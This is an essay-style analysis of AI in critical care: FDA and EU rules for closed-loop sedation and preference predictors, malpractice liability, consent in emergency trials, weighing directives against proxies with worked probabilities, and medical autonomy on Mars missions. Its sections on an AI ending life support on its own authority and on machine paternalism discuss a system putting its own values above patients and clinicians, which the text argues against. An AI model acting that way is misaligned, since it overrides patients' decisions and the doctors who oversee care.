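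Two other proposals would expand AI's authority over treatment without making it a patient's proxy. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a conservative group that drafts legislation for states, defines a "fully autonomous" AI that could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case. The federal Healthy Technology Act, introduced in 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA authorized it.

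A patient can already give a predictor an indirect role. The Utah Legislature's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since January 2026, lets her leave instructions about "how a health care decision will be made" and who should be consulted. If her husband is her agent, she could instruct him to consult a predictor about dialysis and depart from its prediction only for a good reason, and he would have a duty to comply. It is less clear that she could order him to follow every prediction, because the predictor would then be making the decisions, and the statute does not allow her to appoint it to do so.

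If she left no such instruction, her husband would have to follow any wishes of hers he knew or could reasonably find out. An old email in which she discussed ventilators might well count. A 79% probability based on strangers' answers is much weaker evidence because it does not record any wish of hers.

### Rules for the device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Manufacturers of most class II devices seek clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Sedasys and GE HealthCare's end-tidal control both went through premarket approval. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through De Novo classification. The FDA has also published guidance on the design of closed-loop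 devices.

Software that only gives advice may not need FDA review. Under a 2016 federal law, some programs that advise health professionals do not count as devices, provided they do not analyze images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. A predictor that gave its answer directly to the woman's husband would not fit this exclusion. But its developer could argue that predicting a preference is not a medical purpose. If that argument succeeded, the FDA would have no authority over the predictor.

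The European Union puts closed-loop medical systems in class III, its strictest class. Rule 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) places a treatment device in this class if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it manages the patient. Under Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is also in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, notes that the regulation has no safety requirements specific to closed loops, so manufacturers must apply the general ones.

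According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most medical devices that contain AI will also have to meet the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* (2026) sets out the duty of human oversight, which requires that staff be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it "in a safe state". Simply stopping the pump during an operation would not meet the safe-state requirement, because the woman might wake up. The provider must also help staff stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

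These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law published on EUR-Lex, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Stand-alone systems on the Act's own high-risk list must comply from December 2, 2027. The law firm Cooley says models already on sale by the relevant date can stay on sale if their design does not change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The rules may change again before they take effect, because the Commission has proposed applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The Council of the European Union reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

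The AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs and excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A PID controller with fixed constants is therefore probably exempt, though it would still be a class III device.

A preference predictor might avoid both sets of rules. The device regulation classifies a product by its manufacturer's intended purpose, and finding out what a patient wants is arguably neither diagnosis nor treatment. The AI Act's own list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not end-of-life decisions. Europe could have strict rules for a pump that holds the woman's BIS at 50 and hardly any for a model that estimates whether she would want to go on living.

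### Decisions without a human

Data protection law would still apply to the predictor. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. When the decision uses health data, the main exceptions are the person's explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest. The woman could give explicit consent to automated anesthesia before her operation, but she could not give consent while in a coma. It is unclear how far the article applies to a pump that changes its rate every few seconds.

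Having a doctor click "accept" may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if whoever receives it draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a predictor's percentage could count as an automated decision if a hospital almost always followed it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rule for most kinds of data but kept tight limits on decisions that use health data.

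The United States has no general federal equivalent. The Colorado General Assembly counts 247 bills on AI and health in at least 41 states between 2023 and 2025. Many of the laws that keep decisions with clinicians concern insurers. According to the American Medical Association, Texas bars companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", while Nebraska only bars insurers from making AI the sole basis for a denial. Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity. Holland & Knight (2026) report that Georgia will require a licensed provider's approval from January 2027.

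Laws like these would not let an algorithm alone deny payment for the woman's tenth day in intensive care, but they do not apply to the pump beside her bed. Licensing laws are more relevant to the pump, because they allow only licensed people to practice medicine. A separate 2025 Texas law allows clinicians to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they stay within their license and review the records the AI creates.

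### An overdose while the doctor is next door

Suppose the hospital used an automated system to sedate the woman for the colonoscopy that found her tumor. Muscle activity in her forehead raises the BIS, so the system treats her as too awake and gives more propofol. The anesthesiologist has gone to help a patient in the next room. The woman's breathing slows and an alarm sounds, but nobody in the room knows what to do. By the time the anesthesiologist returns six minutes later, lack of oxygen has damaged the woman's brain.

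To win a negligence claim against the anesthesiologist, the patient or her representative must show that a reasonably careful colleague would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the injury. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' standards call for qualified anesthesia staff to be in the room throughout. An anesthesiologist called away to an emergency must weigh it against the patient's condition and choose someone to take over. The anesthesiologist could reasonably leave her with a nurse anesthetist to help with a cardiac arrest next door, but would struggle to defend leaving her alone with the machine to start a routine case, however well the machine performs on average.

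The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, but many American anesthesiologists are independent contractors, which complicates the claim. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it assigned one anesthesiologist to two rooms because the machine was supposed to cover one of them, or never arranged for the alarm to sound in the other room. In England, patients treated by the National Health Service normally sue the hospital trust, not the doctor.

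She could argue that the manufacturer's design was defective because the software did not check the BIS against her breathing. In the United States, her chances depend on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that would require a different design or warning from the one the FDA approved. The Court had left most such claims open for cleared devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Patients can therefore find it harder to sue over devices the FDA examined most closely, unless the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

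This can leave part of the harm uncompensated. Suppose a jury values her injury at $2 million and puts 40% of the fault on the hospital, 30% on the anesthesiologist and 30% on the manufacturer. In some states, each defendant pays only its own share, even if another party at fault is immune. If federal law blocked her claim against the manufacturer, she would lose $600,000.

European patients will soon have an easier way to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software and does not require proof of negligence. It also lets a court presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. For example, a patient could not easily prove a defect in a dosing rule that software learned by trial and error.

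If the system had warned of slow breathing and the anesthesiologist had silenced the alarm and left, the claim against the anesthesiologist would be much stronger and the manufacturer's defense would improve. If the software had reached its dose limit and the anesthesiologist had raised it, as happened with several patients in Joosten and colleagues' trial, the court would ask whether that was reasonable for this patient. Overriding the software is not negligent just because the software turned out to be right, and following it does not excuse a dose that a careful doctor would have questioned.

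Jurors may still favor doctors who agree with the software. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge an imaginary malpractice case. When an AI system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage. If real juries behave this way, fear of lawsuits could encourage the over-reliance that the AI Act asks hospitals to guard against.

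### Testing on people who cannot consent

Trials during planned surgery can ask patients in advance. For people who are already unconscious, researchers need another legal route.

| Route | When it is available | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy consent | Researchers can reach an authorized proxy in time | The proxy receives full information and can withdraw the patient |
| US emergency exception | The condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and there is no time for consent | Community consultation, public notice and an independent data monitoring committee |
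| Deferred consent in EU device trials | There is no time for consent, and the patient may benefit directly | Minimal added risk, no known earlier objection, and a request for consent as soon as possible |
| Consultation in England and Wales | The study concerns the patient's condition and could not be done as well only with people who have capacity | Researchers follow a consultee's advice that she would decline, and generally stop if she appears to object |

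The US exception to informed consent in research, 21 CFR 50.24, is deliberately narrow. Researchers must show that treatment has to start before they could get a proxy's consent, and they must commit to trying to reach a proxy within the time available. If they cannot find one, they must try to ask another family member whether that person objects. The FDA must separately authorize the study, and a physician not involved in it must agree.

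ACTiVE, the ventilator trial that enrolled patients first and asked for consent afterwards, would probably not have qualified for an exception to consent in the United States, because conventional ventilation already works well. American researchers would usually need a proxy's consent before randomizing patients who can't consent themselves, and could seldom get it within the hour that ACTiVE allowed. Silent trials, in which nobody acts on the software's advice, are easier to conduct. Since 2024, FDA rules have let ethics boards waive consent for some minimal-risk studies.

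Under deferred consent, the proxy or recovered patient decides whether the patient stays in the study and whether researchers may use her data. The term is misleading, because nobody can consent to something that has already happened. The EU's amending law also opened the AI Act's scheme for real-world testing to AI in medical devices, but developers must still follow the device rules. The scheme requires informed consent, with an exception only for law enforcement, so it doesn't let developers skip consent when testing on people in a coma.

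In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act* also lets researchers proceed in an emergency when there is no time to consult anyone, provided that a doctor who is not involved in the project agrees or they follow a procedure approved in advance. Drug trials have their own regulations. Even though the patient lacks capacity, researchers may not do anything she appears to object to, including by resisting, unless they are protecting her from harm or reducing her pain or discomfort.

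That rule would be hard to apply to a trial of an automatic sedation system that gives more drug when the patient moves, because the drug could hide her resistance. The researchers might argue that the system was easing her discomfort, but they could not know this unless it paused and someone checked why she was moving.

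## How should an AI weigh a directive, a proxy and its own judgment when they conflict?

An AI that helps care for an unconscious patient should follow a clear directive that fits her situation. If the directive is unclear, the AI should treat her proxy's account and its own prediction as evidence of what she would want. It should not end life support on its own authority. This position combines parts of four rules, each of which has serious defenders but handles at least one case badly.

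### Four rules

*Strict precedence* puts a valid directive first, then the proxy's substituted judgment, then best interests. Most legal statutes adopt this order, according to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*. A patient can rely on it because her directive will hold even if her husband or doctor later disagrees or a program recommends something else. It works badly when a technicality decides the outcome. Mental Capacity Law and Policy warns that a heartfelt refusal can lose its binding force because it wasn't witnessed. A valid refusal may also bind doctors in an illness the patient never imagined.

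*Weighing the evidence* means treating the directive, the proxy and the prediction as evidence of what the patient would choose now. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* describes a legal standard of this kind, "presumed will", which draws on a person's statements, values, habits and earlier choices. Earp and colleagues likewise want families to treat their proposed predictor's output as one more source of evidence. Under this rule, a document with a missing signature still counts, but it carries less weight.

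A signed refusal is a decision as well as evidence of what the patient wants, and treating it only as evidence can lead a hospital to override it. Suppose an unconscious woman has signed a refusal of treatment, and such refusals match what patients still want 95% of the time. Her husband, who is right 68% of the time, and a model that is right 75% of the time both say she would accept treatment. If their errors are independent, the combined probability that she would refuse is 75%. A hospital that required 90% before stopping treatment would have honored her refusal on its own, but would now keep treating her because of two less reliable predictions.

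The *best interests* standard treats the patient's wishes as one factor among several. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that preferences are central to this standard too, so it often gives the same answer as the other standards. It also allows decisions to reflect pain or an unexpected recovery, and it still works when nobody knows the patient, but someone has to decide how much weight to give her wishes.

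In *Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another* (Charles, 2016), an English judge had to decide for Briggs, a police officer in a minimally conscious state who had left no binding refusal of treatment and appointed no attorney. The hospital's lawyer argued that Briggs should not lose a future in which he might become content, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway. The judge accepted a very strong presumption in favor of preserving life but let Briggs's wishes prevail because the judge was sure what they were, UK Human Rights Blog (2017) reports. A less certain judge might have ruled the other way. A program applying this rule would need its own figure for the value of a contented life that the patient had not wanted.

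Under *deferral*, the AI acts only to keep options open until a human decides. English law's rules on *Advance decisions to refuse treatment* similarly let doctors give life-sustaining treatment despite an apparent refusal while a court considers a question about it. With deferral, the AI needs no view about what the patient wants. But deferral fails a Jehovah's Witness who has validly refused blood. A transfusion would keep him alive while people examined the document, yet it is exactly what he refused, and nobody can undo it.

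### How sure is sure enough?

A predictor's threshold of k/(k + 1) applies equally to doctors who weigh several sources of evidence. It follows from comparing the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the woman would refuse to stay on life support. Wrongly continuing costs 1, and wrongly ending treatment costs k. The expected costs are then:

- continue: p × 1
- end: (1 − p) × k

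If wrongly ending treatment is k times as bad as wrongly continuing it, ending treatment has the lower expected harm only when the probability that ending it is right is greater than k/(k + 1). If k is 9, that probability must be above 90%.

Suppose she left no directive, and her husband and the model both say she would refuse. Start with even odds, meaning that before hearing from either of them, doctors think refusal and acceptance equally likely. Each source that says "refuse" multiplies the odds by its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong:

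1 × (0.68 / 0.32) × (0.75 / 0.25) = 1 × 2.125 × 3 = 6.375

Odds of 6.375 to 1 are a probability of about 86%. That is below the 90% threshold, so treatment continues even though both sources indicate that she would not want it.

The 86% figure is correct only if the husband's mistakes and the model's are unrelated. In 100 such cases, they would both be right in 51 and both be wrong in 8, so they would be right in 86% of the 59 cases where they agree. But they may share a source of error, such as an old email that both give too much weight. If they are both wrong in 16 cases instead of 8, they are both right in 59, so they are right in only 79% of the 75 cases where they agree.

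The starting odds matter just as much. If a survey found that 80% of people in her condition would refuse, the odds would start at 4 to 1 and the same two answers would give 96%. However, if a model was trained on that survey, its answer already reflects the survey, and counting the survey again would make the doctors overconfident. The same double counting occurs when a personal predictor finds nothing relevant in her records and, as Marchegiani warns, falls back on population patterns.

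### Who chooses the ratio?

The table applies different loss ratios to the same patient, with the same two answers.

| Wrongly ending treatment is... | Confidence needed to end it | Unrelated errors (86%) | Shared errors (79%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as wrongly continuing | 50% | End | End |
| 3 times as bad | 75% | End | End |
| 5 times as bad | 83% | End | Continue |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | Continue | Continue |

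With unrelated errors, the decision changes at a ratio of about 6.4, so whoever sets the ratio may decide whether she lives.

Legislatures and courts already make choices like this when they set a standard of proof. The US Supreme Court's 1990 *Cruzan* decision concerned Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state after a car accident. Missouri required "clear and convincing" evidence that she would have refused her feeding tube. The evidence was mainly her remark to a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable", and Missouri's highest court found it insufficient.

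The majority let Missouri keep its rule. They reasoned that new evidence or medical progress might still correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment, but nothing can correct a mistaken withdrawal. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that from the patient's point of view "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable", because a later withdrawal cannot undo the harm done in the meantime. He also doubted that new evidence would appear.

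Former co-workers later came forward with more evidence of Cruzan's wishes, and in December 1990 a Missouri judge allowed her parents to have her feeding tube removed. The Supreme Court majority was right that continuing treatment left room to correct a mistake, but by then she had spent almost eight years in a condition she had apparently said she would not want to live in.

Other legal systems set different defaults. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* contrasts systems that rely on what a reasonable person would choose with those that, like Israel's law on dying patients, presume a wish to go on living unless there is proof otherwise. In the formula, this presumption means a high k, a starting probability that favors treatment, or both.

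The patient is the best person to set the ratio, while she can. She could state on a form whether it would be worse to die when she might have recovered or to live for years in a condition she had refused, and how much worse. If she has not answered, the law or a public body should set the default. A software company has the weakest claim to set the ratio, but its engineers will do so without debate if they choose 90% because it is a round number.

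### What a trial of treatment buys

Doctors can often use a time-limited trial instead of stopping life support immediately or continuing it indefinitely. The team and the patient's proxy agree to use life support for a fixed period and then decide again. Ten and Tsai (2026), in *Between doing everything or letting go*, stress that they should also agree in advance on which clinical signs would count as improvement.

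To illustrate the value of the delay, suppose 100 patients are in the woman's condition and all would refuse life support if they could never live independently again. Suppose also that, with continued treatment, 30 would regain independence and 70 would survive but not regain it. After ten days, the agreed signs of improvement appear in 27 of the 30 and 10 of the 70, and doctors end treatment for the other 63.

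| Plan | Could have recovered, but die | Survive in a condition they refused | Have ten unwanted days, then die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue for everyone | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Ten-day trial | 3 | 10 | 60 |

Suppose ten unwanted days are a tenth as bad as long survival in a condition the patient refused. With a loss ratio of 9, the total losses are 270 for stopping now, 70 for continuing and 43 for the trial. With a ratio of 1, they are 30, 70 and 19. The trial has the lowest total in both cases, so people who disagree sharply about the ratio could still agree to wait ten days.

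Studies of cancer patients suggest that early observation is informative. *Intensive care of the cancer patient* describes a trial of this kind at the Saint-Louis hospital in Paris, in which nothing doctors knew at admission distinguished the patients who survived intensive care from those who died. Those who died had significantly more organ failure only after the third day. The right length for a trial depends on the illness. *When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis* suggests one to four days for many solid tumors with a poor outlook, but as long as 8 to 12 days for some blood cancers.

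Some evidence also suggests that time-limited trials shorten intensive care without increasing deaths. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (Chang, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned study in which doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals would use these trials routinely. In the results, published in 2021, the median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, and about 58% of patients died in hospital both before and after the change. The study had only 209 patients and no randomized comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain the shorter stays.

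But waiting can also harm the patient. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* asks whether doctors should offer such trials to people with little chance of survival, and cites a finding that only 26% of intensive care patients aged 80 and over had returned to their earlier level of function after a year. The breathing tube and repeated airway suctioning can hurt a patient who is partly aware. A patient who refused these treatments has grounds for complaint even if she feels nothing, just as she would if a surgeon operated on her without consent and left no scar. In the example, at a ratio of 1, the trial is worse than stopping now if ten unwanted days are more than 28% as bad as long unwanted survival.

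Delay can remove the option of letting a patient die by stopping her ventilator, because she may start to breathe on her own. An AI that defers to humans should therefore not assume that more treatment always keeps more options open. Holding her oxygen and blood pressure steady for a day usually keeps them open, but a human should decide whether to cut a surgical opening in her neck for long-term ventilation, because that commits her further to treatment. If she is being treated on a trial basis, the AI should also ask for a decision on the agreed date so that the trial doesn't become indefinite treatment.

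### A clear refusal and a hopeful forecast

Suppose the woman signed a properly witnessed refusal of any ventilator beyond seven days, even if her life was at risk. On the eighth day, her doctors estimate that she has a 60% chance of living independently. Strict precedence requires them to stop ventilation, while a best-interests rule would probably have them continue. Weighing the evidence could go either way, depending on how much a good forecast raises the chance that she would have changed her mind. Under deferral, the ventilator stays on until a human confirms what the document means.

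A hopeful forecast may show that she did not have this situation in mind, but it cannot show that her values were wrong. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, her refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she did not anticipate the present circumstances and that they would have affected her decision. If she wrote that she feared ending up helpless, a 60% chance of independence may well be such a circumstance. If she wrote "even if my doctors expect me to recover", it is not, and they should stop treatment.

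Doctors could abuse this exception by calling every good forecast an unforeseen circumstance, and then no refusal would bind them. An AI can help by showing her exact words beside the forecast and asking the doctors which circumstance she did not anticipate, but it should not answer for them. The Act gives them room to check, because a doctor who continues treatment is not liable unless satisfied that a valid refusal applies. It also protects a doctor who stops treatment in the reasonable belief that one applies. Once the doctors are satisfied, they cannot justify another week of ventilation as caution, because they would be treating her against her will.

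### A husband who contradicts the document

Suppose a woman who is now unconscious refused long-term ventilation in her directive, but her husband tells the doctors to continue it. Their response should depend on his reason. If he says he cannot bear to lose her, he is expressing his own wish, which deserves kindness but is not evidence of hers. If he says she told him a month ago, after visiting a friend on a ventilator, that she had changed her mind, he may be reporting that she revoked the directive. English law lets people withdraw such a refusal orally.

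The ranking of directive and proxy can also change. If a patient signs a refusal of treatment and later gives her husband a lasting power of attorney covering the same treatment, English law treats the refusal as no longer valid. A program that always put the written refusal above the proxy would misapply the law in this case. To apply it correctly, the program needs the dates of both documents.

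She may also have wanted her proxy to have some leeway. *Navigating Conflicts Between Expressed Wishes and Best Interests*, an article for family doctors, advises clinicians to record how strictly a patient wants her directive followed and how much leeway her proxy should have. Smith, Lo and Sudore (2013) make leeway one of five questions for these conflicts. The others are whether there is an emergency, how likely the benefits are to outweigh the burdens given her values, how well the directive fits the situation, and how well the proxy represents her interests.

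These questions suit an AI assistant because it can look for the dates, the leeway clause and any note of the later conversation without having a say in the decision. If the doctors then intend to override the husband, they should already have told him the circumstances in which they may do so. *Incompletely Theorized Agreement and Accommodated Disagreement in the Surrogate Wars* argues that good faith requires hospitals to disclose such override provisions. A hospital that lets software flag proxies as unreliable should disclose that as well.

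Relatives may also disagree. In a composite case that Ten and Tsai describe, a young man remained unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. His father wanted treatment to continue, his mother feared he would not want more suffering, and his wife could not decide. A week-long trial brought no recovery. His parents gradually accepted comfort care, but his wife still struggled with it because he had always talked about their future. More medical information narrowed the disagreement but did not settle what he would have wanted. A program's percentage probably would not have settled that either.

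### Nobody to ask

The unidentified man of about 80 has no directive and no proxy. A survey result that 90% of people his age would refuse a ventilator in his condition only just meets the threshold at a loss ratio of 9, but easily exceeds it at a ratio of 3. Because nobody can speak for him, the decision depends almost entirely on the choice of ratio.

Courts face the same difficulty. 39 Essex Chambers, a group of English barristers, contrasts Briggs with the later case of a man known as RY, in which the judge tried hard to find out what the patient would have wanted but could not. Without the person's wishes as a starting point, the decision has to rest on burdens, benefits and the value of life.

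Medical Futility Blog's *Robot Surrogates* (2026) argues that models that predict a patient's wishes are best used for patients with no family or friends to speak for them, since the committees, doctors or public guardians who now decide for them are strangers. It asks whether a "robot surrogate" should guide that decision-maker, set the default choice or make the decision. Guidance is reasonable if the model has passed good tests. A default is riskier for these patients than for someone whose husband could object to it. Letting the model decide would remove the last person who might notice that a patient is unusual.

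Deferral also works poorly if nobody is responsible for deciding, because each shift can leave the question to the next. The hospital should name a decision-maker from outside the treating team, start a time-limited trial and keep trying to establish the patient's identity. The AI can help with the search and, on the agreed date, show the decision-maker the forecast and the survey.

### When should the AI's own judgment count?

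"The AI's judgment" can mean a medical forecast, a prediction of what the patient would choose, or a moral view, and these deserve very different weights.

An AI's estimate that a patient "has a 30% chance of living independently" is a medical forecast, and it should count as much as the AI's record of accuracy justifies. That record needs to be read with caution, because if treatment is withdrawn after a poor forecast, the patient may die before anyone can learn whether the forecast was wrong. If the AI has proved more accurate than doctors, they should rely on its forecast. The forecast can also properly be used to correct a husband who believes his wife will wake tomorrow, since knowing her well doesn't help him interpret her brain scan.

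A statement such as "she would probably refuse" predicts a preference, so it should count only as evidence, and only when her own instructions leave the question open. Critics whom Earp and colleagues quote argue that a predictor should clearly outperform proxies before anyone uses it to question them or settle their disputes. The accuracy figures used above support this view. If the model predicts that she would refuse and her husband says "continue", the probability that she would refuse is 59%. Even if the model were right 95% of the time, the probability would fall just short of the 90% needed to stop treatment at a loss ratio of 9. A disagreement like this is therefore a reason to continue treatment for now and look for more evidence.

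Doctors should ask the husband what she would want before they show him the model's prediction. Otherwise he may adjust his answer to match it, and his agreement will give them little new information.

A statement such as "a life like that is not worth prolonging" is a moral view and should have no weight of its own. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Weinstein, with Ogan Gurel, 2026) describes a retired teacher whose symptom checker favored an invasive heart procedure. The teacher most wanted to avoid a long recovery and to travel to see grandchildren, and medication suited those goals better. "Can't ever" is too strong, because a program could have used those goals if someone had entered them, but it should not supply goals of its own.

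Developers cannot remove moral views from a system just by forbidding it to state them, which is why Ahmad asks, "Whose moral universe does the model inhabit?" A loss ratio contains a moral view, and so does a reward for survival. The default recommendations of the language models in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* also contain moral views, and they differ from model to model.

An AI's moral argument can still be useful. The AI might point out that the doctors gave more weight to a similar refusal last month, or that the husband has described only his own fears. People can check such a point and accept or reject it on its merits, but they should not count it as another family member's opinion.

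### The charge of machine paternalism

Paternalism means overriding a person's choices for her own good. McDougall (2019) warned of a computerized version after examining IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments largely by how long patients survived. Patients may care more about side effects or time at home. If doctors follow such a ranking, the values built into the program replace the patient's, even though nobody has openly overruled her. McDougall proposed designing systems that can take each patient's values as an input.

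An AI recommendation can put pressure on clinicians even when a human makes the final decision. In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), the philosopher de Melo-Martín argues that the recommendation changes the position of the doctor who receives it. A doctor who follows it and gets a bad result can share the blame with the hospital and the vendor, while one who rejects it may look reckless. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a legal pressure as well. Courts prefer substituted judgment, when it is available, to best interests, so a clinical team might feel bound by a program presented as providing it.

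Defenders reply that the alternative is often human paternalism, since doctors and relatives also impose their own values, usually without stating them. Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor can be useful without making the decision. A prediction could even protect a patient from paternalism. If the model and an old letter both suggest that she would refuse a treatment her doctors favor, her husband can show them that evidence.

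How persuasive this reply is depends partly on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes sovereignty, meaning that a person makes her own informed decision, from authenticity, meaning that her treatment fits her preferences. A prediction does nothing for sovereignty, but neither does a proxy's guess. An accurate prediction can serve authenticity. A clear directive serves both, which is a good reason to let it outrank any prediction.

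The charge is strongest when software overrules a decision the patient made, including her choice of proxy, and weaker when she made no decision and the software only informs people who would otherwise be guessing.

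## Who decides when a spacecraft crew member is incapacitated far from Earth?

On a mission to Mars, the crew would have to treat many emergencies before a doctor on Earth could reply. Space agencies are developing software to advise the crew, but people would make the decisions. On the International Space Station, by contrast, a flight surgeon (a doctor in mission control) can talk the crew through treatment as it happens. The station's crew medical officer is often an astronaut with about 40 hours of medical training. If someone falls seriously ill, the plan is to stabilize them and bring them home, as NASA did for the first time in January 2026.

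### Forty minutes for an answer

Cypko, Straube and colleagues, in *Digital Health for Space*, grade missions by how much medical help can reach them.

| Place | One-way signal delay | Time to return | Medical autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | Up to 0.25 seconds | 3–6 hours | Level 0: doctors on Earth guide care |
| Moon | 1.2–2.6 seconds | 3–5 days | Level 1: the crew copes with gaps in contact |
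| Mars | 4–24 minutes | 6–9 months, or over a year if the crew must wait for the planets to line up | Level 2: the crew handles emergencies itself |
| Beyond Mars | Hours, or no contact | Not possible | Level 3: the crew has no outside help |

These levels measure how isolated a crew is. They do not determine how much authority its software should have, because a crew with no link to Earth could still make every decision itself.

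The link can also fail completely. *Enabling Earth-Independent Medical Operations* (Mani, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) plans for blackouts of up to two weeks, and the Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001) estimated that a Mars crew would have contact only half the time. No cargo ship could bring more drugs. According to Mani and colleagues, NASA now expects a four-person crew to include a physician and a second member with paramedic-level training. If the physician is the patient, the second member has to take over.

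Many medical emergencies could not wait for help from Earth. For *Basic principles and concept design of a real-time clinical decision support system* (Garcia-Gomez, 2020), three emergency doctors reviewed 100 health problems that might threaten a mission. Each chose between 14 and 32 that could strike suddenly, threaten life and need treatment within 15 minutes. All three agreed on eight: heart attack or angina, cardiac arrest, severe allergic reaction, chest injury, electric shock, seizures, shock from blood loss, and shock from nerve damage. Their disagreement about the rest suggests that eight is a low estimate.

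Little evidence exists on how to treat serious medical emergencies in space. For *Managing Select Medical Emergencies During Long-Duration Space Missions*, Tran, Pollock and colleagues (2025) searched for research on ten serious conditions and found 99 studies. Only four concerned strokes, and none described treating a heart attack in flight. The missions studied lasted 5 to 438 days, and none of the data came from beyond the Moon.

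In the most useful real case, an astronaut on the space station developed a blood clot in a neck vein, took blood thinners for about three months, and did well. Doctors on Earth guided the treatment, and a cargo ship delivered the tablets that replaced the first injections, but a Mars crew could not count on either kind of help.

### Anesthesia in a closed cabin

A crew would rarely need general anesthesia. *Artificial intelligence applications in space medicine* (Cheung, De Louche and Komorowski, 2023) cites an estimated 2.56% risk (about 1 in 39) of a condition that might require it during a 950-day Mars mission with six people. The estimate comes from earlier spaceflights and comparable groups on Earth, so the risk for a real Mars crew could be quite different.

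The usual methods of anesthesia would be hard to use on a spacecraft. Anesthetic gas could leak into the cabin and affect the person giving it, and nobody knows enough about how the gas spreads in weightlessness. The Institute of Medicine therefore recommended intravenous drugs. It also advised against muscle relaxants, because a paralyzed patient cannot breathe without someone else's help.

Keeping a patient's airway open is a skill that fades without practice. In one experiment, people worked underwater on a floating dummy to simulate weightlessness, and 10 to 15% of attempts to place a breathing tube failed. A laryngeal mask, which sits above the windpipe, was easier to insert but gives less protection if the patient vomits. The Institute of Medicine noted that even this test lacked the stress of a real emergency.

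Astronauts lose blood volume in weightlessness, so a standard dose of propofol could lower their blood pressure more than it would on Earth. Some drugs could also expire during a Mars mission. Diaz and colleagues (2024) found that 54 of 91 medications on the space station had a shelf life of 36 months or less. An expired drug may still work, but the crew would not know how well.

Cheung and colleagues prefer regional anesthesia, which numbs only part of the body. If the patient has to be unconscious, they suggest ketamine, which doctors on Earth often use where equipment is scarce. They also list closed-loop anesthesia as one of the more promising technologies to adapt for space.

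A closed-loop controller could manage the dose while the only trained caregiver dealt with bleeding or a broken bone. Because it responds to the patient's brain waves, it could also partly correct for an aging drug or changes in the body. But it would do this by giving more of the drug, which would use up the supply faster and could hide that the drug had weakened. The controller could not insert a laryngeal mask, clear vomit or find a vein.

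Ketamine often leaves the BIS high, or even raises it, when the patient is unconscious. A controller that relied on the BIS could therefore treat a well-anesthetized astronaut as nearly awake and add propofol she did not need. Engineers would have to find a different signal or drug before combining the two proposals.

Even Sedasys needed an anesthesia professional close by, and a spacecraft would probably carry nobody with that training. Crews should therefore use the lightest sedation that works and prefer methods that let the patient breathe without assistance.

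### Sleeping through the journey

Some mission designers want to put healthy astronauts into torpor, a state like hibernation in which the body uses much less energy. In a design the European Space Agency (ESA) studied in 2019, the crew would sleep in cooled pods for 180 days on the way to Mars and then take 21 days to recover. ESA estimated that this could cut the mass of the crew's quarters by about a third.

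The evidence so far comes from rodents. Takahashi and colleagues (2020) activated a group of brain cells in mice and kept them in a state like hibernation for more than a day. Yang and colleagues (2023) produced a similar state with pulses of ultrasound and maintained it for 24 hours, using a controller that gave another pulse whenever the animal began to warm up. The effect was weaker in rats, which, like humans, do not naturally enter torpor.

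No one has put a healthy person into torpor. The closest medical practice is cooling patients to about 33°C after a cardiac arrest, usually for about a day. Their bodies try to keep warm, so they need sedatives and sometimes muscle relaxants to stop them from shivering. In natural torpor, the temperature that the body tries to maintain is itself lower. In a trial of about 1,900 patients, Dankiewicz and colleagues (2021) found that cooling did not reduce deaths and caused dangerous heart rhythms more often.

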